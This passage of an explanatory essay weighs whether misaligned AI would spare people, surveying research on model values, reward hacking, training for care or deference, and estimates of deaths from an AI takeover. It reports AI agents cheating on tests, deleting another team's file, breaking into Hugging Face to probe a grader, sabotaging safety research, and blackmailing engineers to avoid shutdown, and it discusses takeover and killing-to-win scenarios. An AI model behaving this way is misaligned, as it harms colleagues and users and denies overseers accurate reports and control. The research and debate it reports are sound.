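Probably nobody at OpenAI intended these rankings. They are still some evidence against complete indifference, because a model that gave people no weight would not consistently prefer saving more of them. But the model was choosing between sentences and gave up nothing by choosing, and small changes of wording may affect the result. The logarithm here applies to the number of people saved, not to the AI's own resources as in the example of the billion galaxies, so it doesn't show what a model would sacrifice to save them.

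Other experiments look for values that influence a model's answers but that the model doesn't mention. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes one in her summary of a podcast episode with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI did not lower the estimates. If a model can favour its maker in what should be an objective forecast, its statements about how much it cares for people are a poor guide to how it will act.

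### Harm without ill will

Some models cheat when they do real work. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score by exploiting the way somebody checks its work instead of doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

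The agent was not hostile to the other team. When it deleted the file, it behaved much like the robot that knocks over a vase because nobody gave it a reason not to. An agent that cared about the other team's work would have checked first.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These differences, even between models from the same company, suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

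UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, came to a similar view after examining cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model went outside the permitted scope or broke the rules without being prompted to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the model it used to look for these cases may miss some. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in the study tried to cheat, and quotes the institute's conclusion that training techniques, "and not just raw capability", substantially shape this behaviour.

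A model's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that the checkers would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat did little to deter agents, since 34% still cheated afterward. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen any earlier work.

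These agents look neither hostile nor dependably considerate. Some are honest when they work alone, but one bad example can be enough to make them cheat. Cheating in a programming exercise doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, though, so an agent could cheat and still give real weight to people's welfare.

Learning to cheat can lead a model to worse behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks at Anthropic went on to sabotage AI safety research and fake good behaviour. The effect largely disappeared when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. Similarly, training on insecure code did less damage when the code was for a security course. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems deceived people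 more and was more likely to sabotage their oversight. It voiced no general malice, so a developer who tested only for hateful answers would have missed the change.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer was grading them, so they caused harm without apparent ill will.

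Blackmail by an AI system need not involve hatred. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that in fictional test scenarios in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Instrumental convergence would predict this, though the models might also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe newer failures in which models working as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These failures are hard to attribute to a single motive, since an agent that assists fraud may be too obedient, while one that coaches a whistleblower may be acting on a concern for the public that its operator never asked for.

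### Training AI to care or to defer

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that people would not keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves by dominating them. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to give AI such instincts technically.

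Hinton accepts half A, since he is looking for a reason for AI to spare people once it can overpower them. The motherly care he proposes is much stronger than the slight care Christiano hopes for, because a mother will usually give up a great deal for her child. But evolution tied a mother's concern to a particular baby, and an AI would need to extend it to billions of adults with their own plans. A mother also constantly overrules her baby for its own good. An AI that treated adults this way might keep everybody alive but leave them very little freedom.

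Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, combines care with deference. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that cares about the people it deals with and others its actions affect. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would. For now, however, the constitution gives not undermining human oversight a higher priority than Claude's own ethical judgement, and rules out lying or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so Claude could have bad values without knowing it.

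Microsoft puts still more emphasis on deference. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft that the company published in September ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, so no one can say how well models would follow it. As long as a model did follow it, people could stop that model even if it cared nothing for them.

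Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, compared the two approaches experimentally by writing three constitutions. The first described a virtuous agent based on Aristotle's ethics, with honesty, justice and temperance but also autonomy and a sense of its own worth. The second described a subordinate agent that accepts human authority and the function humans assign it. The third was a general set of rules for being helpful and harmless.

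To train a model on a constitution, the researchers had a model with little safety training answer a dangerous request, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet. Another model used the constitution to criticise and rewrite the answer, and the researchers then trained the first model on the rewritten answer. They did this with a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main experiments with two larger ones, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

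One test checked whether the models would endorse each of 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, escaping monitoring and standing their ground. In another, a user with apparent authority pressed an AI assistant over several turns to give up some of its access or independence. A third used 240 scenarios in which an assistant learned from an email inbox that its organisation planned to replace or restrict it. The assistant could respond by arguing, bargaining or blackmailing someone.

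The virtuous models scored worst on these tests and the subordinate ones best. More training in virtue made an ordinary harmless model endorse more of the risky statements. But the virtuous models reliably refused requests for help with weapons, crime or harassment, while the subordinate ones were the easiest to misuse, as one would expect of models trained to defer to whoever is in charge.

The title overstates the result. The tests mostly measured a wish for independence, which the virtuous constitution explicitly encouraged, so the outcome is not very surprising and does not show that concern for others makes a model resist control. A constitution that encouraged a great deal of concern but very little self-assertion, closer to what Hinton has in mind, might have produced a different pattern. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not reveal an AI's ultimate goals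 and that a virtuous superintelligence might well let people flourish, but they worry that people would no longer have much say in the matter.

The experiment shows that developers should not treat care and obedience as one property. A model could be obedient but indifferent to people. They would then be safe only while it obeyed, and only from harms that none of its users wanted. A model could also care about people and still refuse to let them switch it off. The obedient, indifferent model is the one half A describes, if it becomes powerful enough to stop obeying.

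### Two readings of good behaviour

Most present models are helpful and polite to most people, and the best of them seldom cheat. This may be because training has given them some real concern for people. Research on personas gives this some support by suggesting that a model's conduct depends on a general character and not only on many separate habits. Strengthening the assistant role in Llama removed most of the damage from harmful medical training, including on questions unrelated to medicine. Evans raises the possibility of "emergent alignment", in which training a model to behave well in a narrow area makes it behave better in general. If that works, developers would not have to foresee every situation in which they want an AI to be considerate.

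More capable models do not always behave worse. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least in Gray Swan's test.

The other reading is that models have learned to do what their trainers reward, and may not keep doing so once they have better options. We would expect a low rate of cheating from a model that cares about doing honest work, but also from one whose developers penalised the kinds of cheating they knew how to detect. The two models would behave differently only where nobody could check.

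A good test result may reveal little about whether an AI cares about people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is equally likely to care about people or to care only about its score. A caring AI would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and one that cared only about its score would pass 95% of the time because it could tell what the testers wanted. A pass would then raise the chance that the AI cares from 50% to only 51%. If the second kind of AI would pass just 60% of the time when it believed nobody was watching, a pass under those conditions would raise the chance to 62%. Tests are therefore more informative when the AI has something to gain by behaving badly and no reason to expect to be caught. These conditions become harder to arrange as models get better at recognising tests.

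Researchers can easily change a model's character, which is another reason not to rely on it. A few thousand examples of bad advice can make a model act like a villain, and Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Developers train their models far more than this, and much of that training is aimed at completing difficult tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported promising results from having AI agents work on ten alignment failures, but it had not tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. It also described its evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

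Evans considers current alignment a success for chatbots but nowhere near reliable enough for the much more powerful systems that people may soon trust with far more important decisions. Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent that did a thousand tasks like Gray Swan's each day would cheat about eight times. People can find and undo most of those cheats today, but an AI that could overpower humanity might do irreversible harm by acting badly once.

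## How many people would die if AI systems took power

The death toll of an AI takeover would depend on what the AIs wanted and how they took power. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

Both figures assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, rather than gained it through agreements with people that the AIs mostly honor. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters them beyond recognition without their informed consent, or copies their brains into a computer when they would object even after thinking it over. He counts the outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He describes the essay as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

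### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt accepts half A and considers industrial growth the most likely cause of death. But he thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs in power would have at least a slight reason to spare people. They might care about people themselves, or they might receive payment from somebody else who wants people alive.

A slight reason to spare people might not be enough. AIs racing one another might be unable to accept any delay. An AI might be so impatient that waiting a month would lose it more than a millionth of everything it valued. Or it might never get round to saving anyone, much as human organisations are seldom good at pursuing tiny aims unrelated to their other work, even when those aims take few resources. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such failure at 20%, so the chance that people survive the industrial growth is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

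He then makes two small adjustments. He gives a 30% chance that the AIs would care enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. He also allows that some AIs might not want rapid growth. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Next he considers AIs that want to kill people or do something as bad as death to them. People are prominent in an AI's training, so it could end up with odd wishes about them in particular. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on such a wish would probably replace it with something less specific. He puts the chance of many people dying this way at 8%, and the chance of everyone dying this way at 4%.

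AIs might also kill people in order to take power or hold on to it. If industry doesn't wipe out humanity, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

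This figure is an average of outcomes that range from very few deaths to extinction, not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

### Which numbers matter most

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the 85%. Let r be the chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to spare people, and suppose that everyone dies if they have none. If they do have one, the other two chances of extinction still apply, and 35% of people die on average if humanity survives. The chance of extinction, X, and the expected share of deaths, D, are then

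X = 1 − r × 0.96 × 0.95

D = X + 0.35 × (1 − X).

| Chance of a slight reason to spare people (r) | Chance of extinction (X) | Expected share of deaths (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 41% |
| 85% (Greenblatt's figure) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 35% | 68% | 79% |
| 15% | 86% | 91% |

The last row uses 15%, the top of the 10 to 15% range that a reader on Redwood Research's site said was as high as they could honestly go. The reader gave a 1% chance that training would make an AI care about people in a way that kept them alive. Developers would have to get a great deal right to achieve that, and the reader thinks that if they had, there would probably have been no takeover. This is a good reason to be careful with evidence from well-behaved models, since a takeover would be a sign that training had gone badly wrong.

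Lowering r to 15% makes extinction about four times as likely and nearly doubles the expected deaths. Raising it to 100% reduces the chance of extinction much more than it reduces expected deaths, which fall only to 41%. AIs with a slight reason to spare people could still kill a great many of them while seizing power, because killing them might then gain the AIs far more than a billionth of their resources.

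Greenblatt has revised his estimates more than once. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that AIs in power would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later cut it to 20%. In the discussion of his 2025 essay, he raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to 35%, and the chance of something like extinction to 25%. In the simplified calculation, the 25% figure corresponds to an r of 75%, which gives a 32% chance of extinction and 56% expected deaths.

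He also estimated the two kinds of reason separately. He thought it 35% likely that AIs would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, and 75% likely that trade would give them a reason to. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But the 75% applies only if the AI is interested in such trades and nobody offers it more for some other outcome. Greenblatt agrees that the two chances are linked, so 84% is probably too high. Without trade, r would be 35%, and nearly four fifths of people would die on average.

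### Killing to win

Greenblatt's figure for deaths in the takeover itself relies partly on a comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Several readers thought this comparison too optimistic, because a coup leader wants a population to rule and has to worry about foreign sanctions, while an AI with enough robots would need neither subjects nor trading partners. One reader suggested that such an AI might provoke a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also argued that an AI could often do better by gaining control slowly, since mass killing would provoke a stronger response while people could still fight back.

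He thinks the number of AIs matters too. If many rogue AIs are in different situations, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from killing on a huge scale, and failed attempts could also kill many people.

In his comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance closer to 50% than to 99%. He thought the most likely cause was war between powerful AIs, because an AI that paused to spare people would fall behind its rivals. But if all the AIs paused together for two days, they would lose only about a trillionth of the universe they could eventually reach.

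The AIs might therefore agree to wait. One commenter on the post thought they might well agree only to divide the universe among themselves, and forget to include people in the negotiations.

Christiano's second cause is a weak AI that carries out threats to make people back down, or that can't be sure it is safe while people are alive. The third is an AI with unusual preferences, which might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre or might not like people very much. He considered each of these more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally for their resources.

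This substantially corrects Yudkowsky's line about atoms, but much of the underlying argument still holds. In a war between AIs, people could die without any AI hating them. This could happen even if the AIs cared about people a little, but not enough to risk losing the war for their sake.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that a takeover with few deaths is also most plausible in that case, since people would pose little threat to an AI that far ahead. More gradual progress might give people more warning but could make any conflict deadlier.

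### Rival estimates

Other writers have given very different figures, partly because they start from different assumptions.

The researchers at MIRI believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Their claim therefore takes into account the chance of a takeover, whereas Greenblatt assumes one. In the discussion of Soares's post, Carl Shulman complained that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die. Soares answered that every plausible future he could see for humanity included something he would call death, and he counts it as death if an AI replaces people with an improved imitation of them. Even so, he did not claim to be highly confident in ruling out a small future for people on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo.

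The philosopher Will MacAskill is much more hopeful that some people would survive. In the discussion under Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he gives the human species a more than 50%, and perhaps 80%, chance of surviving this century if it loses power. He grants that "we're atoms that could be used for something else", but "really not many atoms at all". He calculates that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on far less. Only a few AIs would need a motive to keep some people alive, and it could be as weak as nostalgia or a wish to run experiments on them.

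MacAskill's 80% chance that the species survives includes outcomes in which billions of people die. It implies a 20% chance of extinction, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. MacAskill also has a milder kind of takeover in mind, since he expects that people would usually feel fairly content about losing power.

John Clark Levin, who expects people to fight back against an AI that was wrecking their planet, puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89% of humanity. He thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to intermediate death tolls. During a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Levin expects human defences against an AI to behave similarly, either stopping it early or collapsing completely. He also compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone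 on board, and very few kill a third or a half of the passengers.

Levin acknowledges that the comparison is loose. A crash is over in seconds, whereas an AI could stop killing people once they were no longer a threat. His doubt about rationality is harder to dismiss, because today's models often misbehave by slipping into deranged or malicious characters, and an AI in that state might not be weighing people's lives against distant galaxies.

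Levin's 89% also depends on what he counts as a takeover. Overall, he forecasts a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He seems to get 89% by counting only the first two cases as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 is 0.89. If 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points were takeovers in which hardly anyone died, the expected share of people killed would be 33/47, or 70%.

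| Who | What the estimate assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | People lose power | Over 50%, maybe 80%, that the species survives this century |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 50% that billions die |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | About 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin | AI takeover | About 89% of people die on average |
| MIRI | Superintelligence built with present methods | Extinction is the expected outcome |

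Since joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, Christiano has said more about how likely a takeover is than about how many people would survive it. He expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and wrote that "then most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Wells reports, he called it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. Both statements are compatible with his earlier estimate of 50%, and neither gives a new number.

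His sense of urgency has changed more. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover within the next year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* that he gave a broader figure in Toronto, an about 20% chance that misaligned AI would leave a listener dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of the collateral damage within a year. If his 50% from 2023 still holds, a 10% risk of takeover means a 5% chance that billions of people die from one.

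### Payment from aliens, other worlds and simulators

Greenblatt guesses that about 60% of his confidence in AIs having a slight reason to spare people comes from trade, and 40% from the AIs' own concern. In these trades, someone else would give the AI something in return for sparing people, so the people themselves would not have to offer anything. Trade could work even with an AI that has linear returns, meaning it values each additional galaxy as much as the last. Such an AI would exchange one galaxy for two, even though it would not give one up out of slight concern for people.

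The simplest buyers would be aliens. An AI spreading through space might meet a civilisation that wanted humans to exist, and could then sell the people it had saved. It would have to save them without knowing whether it would ever find a buyer. Greenblatt thinks that storing everyone as computer copies might take a trillionth of an AI's resources. If the chance of ever finding a buyer were 1 in 1,000, storing people would be worthwhile for any price above a billionth of the AI's resources.

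In acausal trade, the two sides never meet. Suppose people keep control of their AI in one universe, while a paperclip maximizer takes over in another. The people want the humans in the maximizer's universe to live, and the maximizer wants more paperclips in the people's universe. If each can work out how the other reasons, the people can adopt a policy of making some paperclips provided that such maximizers spare humans. The maximizer can't check whether the people make the paperclips, but if it predicts that they will, sparing humans gets it more paperclips overall. In a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, which gives it a reason to act as it hopes they will.

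Christiano's other suggestion needs no such sophisticated reasoning from the AI. People who had kept control of their own world could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have just defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not be sure it was not in one of these simulations. Let q be the chance it gives to being in one, R the reward for sparing people and c what it would lose by sparing them in reality. It does better to spare them if

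q × R > (1 − q) × c.

If q is 1% and c is a billionth of a universe, the reward only has to be about a ten-millionth of a universe. Christiano thinks people would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he thinks people who ask why an AI would kill them are hoping it would leave them alone, trade with them or care about them, not put them in a zoo run by aliens. He has found evidential cooperation to be "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely, though he had not yet written out his reasons. The reader who gave 10 to 15% adds that worlds where people kept control may be so rare that their inhabitants have very little to bargain with. Aliens would also have to be kind in a particular way, since many might be just as happy with a trillion contented beings of some other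 species.

Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which has the weakness that different gods might demand different things. Some buyers might want living humans with their own star, while others might prefer a preserved copy from 2026 or curiosities for a zoo. An AI that did not yet know which buyers existed could keep most of its options open by scanning everyone and storing the scans. Greenblatt replies that keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources, and that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death.

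Trade could also make matters worse. Greenblatt mentions that an AI, or someone paying it, might hurt people to threaten those who care about them, with results possibly worse than death. An offer could save people only if it influenced the AI before the AI killed them. A weak AI that had to kill quickly to win might not have worked out what distant buyers wanted, or might judge that losing the war would be worse for it than forgoing their payment.

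These arguments make it harder to be certain that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, but they are a poor basis for the 75% that Greenblatt gives to trade, because nobody has any evidence about the buyers. A reader who finds them unconvincing can use one of the lower rows of the first table.

### If most people lived

In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count a loss of power to AI as doom in itself. Shulman argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so the difference between a 50% chance of death and near-certainty matters to them.

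Most people who disagree about how many would die still agree that a takeover would be a disaster even at the lowest estimates. Christiano wrote in 2023 that the chance of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if the expected share of deaths is 25% rather than 90%, because even the survivors would have lost control of the future, which would probably be much worse. In Toronto, Christiano said that if humans lost control, anyone who wanted to stop the AIs, including the president of the United States, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

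## What critics say about the framing

Some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the economist Bryan Caplan, think AI is not dangerous in the way Yudkowsky describes. Others, such as Will MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith, accept that AI could take over but dislike how Yudkowsky and Soares present the danger as near-certain death caused by an alien and indifferent mind.

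### How often people make the argument

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) counted the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show popular with AI researchers and executives. They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third checked their results against the source and produced the final version. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

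Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 209 concerned human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues classed 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. They then had the models group the chains that shared a causal story.

| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
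| AI turns hostile and attacks its makers | Pessimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody has a credible path to superintelligence soon | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | Optimistic | 8 | 8 |
| AI did not evolve, so it lacks the drive to dominate | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AI would protect people through curiosity or lack of interest | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |
| Claims of AI doom are invalid speculation | Optimistic | 2 | 2 |

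The argument closest to Yudkowsky's was the most common one on the pessimistic side, and more than three times as common as the robot uprising. A critic who refutes the uprising has therefore answered a minority view. But its 14 chains are only about an eighth of the 115 on that side, so most of the pessimism had other grounds, such as AI progress outpacing safety work or governments using AI to control their citizens. The counts are also rough, because the largest group includes AIs that harm people for various reasons and Fridman's guests are not a representative sample of experts.

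Koçak and colleagues also compared optimistic chains with pessimistic ones to find where they first disagree. About 40% of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. The two sides mostly agree that extinction would be terrible, but disagree about whether AI would cause it.

### Ambition without hatred

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something. He thinks people who expect a clever machine to seize power are projecting the ambitions of dominant human males onto it. If he is right, Yudkowsky's AI lacks the hatred of a film robot but still has an equally human desire for conquest.

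LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a similar argument on Fridman's podcast. According to Koçak and colleagues' summary, he argued that social species are hardwired to want to dominate, but that developers have no significant incentive to build this desire into AI and have good reasons to make AI submissive.

Soares gives the usual reply in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment. He says an AI could achieve almost any goal better with more resources, which puts it in competition with people whether or not it enjoys winning. On this account, an AI would seek power only as a means and would need no evolved drive to do so. Pinker's premise that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate is close to the orthogonality thesis, and by the same reasoning intelligence does not bring kindness either.

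The reply rebuts the claim that only an evolved creature would seek power. It doesn't show how much power an AI would seek, which is what philosophers dispute about instrumental convergence.

LeCun also proposes that developers build AI that pursues explicit objectives within built-in limits, such as obeying humans, and that they start with systems about as smart as a cat. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades of refinement without first discovering a general theory of safety. He says large language models are not controllable in this way, so his optimism is mostly about a design that differs from the models companies now sell.

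Pinker also objects that the disaster stories require an AI brilliant enough to remake the world but too stupid to understand what people meant. One of Fridman's guests similarly found it contradictory that an AI could cure cancer without realising that the cure should leave the patients alive. This is a good objection to stories about a carelessly worded order, but it does not affect the version in which training gives an AI a different goal from the one its makers intended, because the AI could then understand their wishes perfectly and still have no reason to follow them.

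### Caplan's four answers

In 2016, Yudkowsky put four statements to Caplan, the second of which was the line about atoms. Caplan accepted that line but still rejected the conclusion.

The third statement was that AI might become vastly more capable, perhaps very quickly. Caplan disagreed "at least in spirit" and sided with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the question with Yudkowsky. He said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars in ten years, when his younger son could drive. He also complained that almost anything is a "possibility" and wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter. He refused to name a year but said he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years.

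The last statement was that unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem. Caplan had agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but he thought this a flimsy reason to worry, since no species or group is automatically nice, including humanity. He said Yudkowsky needed to show that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He expected that only governments would build such AIs, and would do so on purpose, and he found these AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. Giving AI a greater role in nuclear politics made him slightly less worried, because human error and passion have played such a large part in it.

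Caplan was right to ask for the stronger premise, which means asking for evidence for half B. His comparison with governments is less convincing because it assumes his answer to the third statement. A hostile government has rivals of similar strength and needs its own people, while a superintelligence might have neither limitation. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and AI has advanced much faster than his remark suggested. But no single AI has suddenly pulled far ahead of the others, so Hanson's side of the debate has not clearly lost.

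One commenter gave each of the four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about. But a 6% chance of a world-destroying AI would be a very large risk. Scott Alexander discusses this kind of calculation in his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He considers it reasonable to object that the case for danger chains together many uncertain assumptions, but he finds it hard to choose probabilities that put the chance of the full disaster within a decade below 5 to 10%.

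Alexander suspects that many people dismiss the argument because it isn't obviously true and, if it were, it would change everything, which would be inconvenient. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts the same way.

### Whether anyone can test the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that data could refute. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they open their essay by noting that critics say this will destroy the world.

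Critics ask that a theory about present training methods predict something about present models, not that anyone produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. In the 2025 book's main chapter on misalignment, they found a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but practically no research on real systems. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

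Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training a model to sound friendly will make it sound friendly whatever its aims are. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. They say the cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

We trust the coworker because we have long experience of people who could poison their colleagues and do not. The comparison leaves this out, and we have no such experience with AIs that could overpower humanity. It also leaves out training, which adjusts an AI thousands of times until it produces the behavior we want. Nobody did that to the coworker's brain to get cookies.

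*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day to explain the difficulty. Testing his loyalty while his army is too small for a coup may reveal little about what he will do once it is large enough for one to succeed. Enlarging the army slowly doesn't remove this problem.

Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but cannot defeat everyone. They compare this to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. People could use this period to find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

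Slow progress would help people catch an AI that misbehaves too early or hides its aims badly. It would help much less with one that behaves well only because it cannot yet win. Optimists also lack a decisive test of their claim that friendly models would remain friendly after gaining enough power to win.

Yudkowsky has made at least one testable prediction. In his 2016 comment to Caplan, he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it was still continuing two years after an AI could pass a strict Turing test, covering every human ability that someone could examine in an hour's conversation. He also doubted that such an AI would exist at all before the end of the world. People can argue about whether today's models would pass, but they have come close enough, with the world still here, to make his prediction look doubtful. This counts against his expectation of a sudden leap in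 ability, but it isn't evidence about whether an indifferent superintelligence would kill people.

### An alien mind made from human text

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI has alien drives and cite six kinds of misbehaviour by real models as evidence. These include blackmail, cheating at coding, extreme flattery, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that all of this is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was a person. They think the list is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones.

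Barnett and colleagues have a point about the word "alien", but human drives would not make a powerful AI safe. An AI with a blackmailer's character would not be indifferent to people, and might be worse than one that was. They reply that such behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is in people, and that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar. Many people would refuse both, because they would not trust even an ordinary person with power over everyone else.

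The book's case for alien drives relies on a comparison with evolution, and Alexander thinks the book handles it remarkably well. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but we use contraception, seek Buddhist enlightenment and launch start-ups. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's aims to end up equally far from what developers reward.

The book's example is Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, it becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat to it with constant delight. In a more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. In another, it spends eternity receiving strange inputs such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp". The Mink that keeps people in cages cares a great deal about what they say, so it isn't indifferent to them. The book's argument about strange aims is therefore broader than the line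 about atoms.

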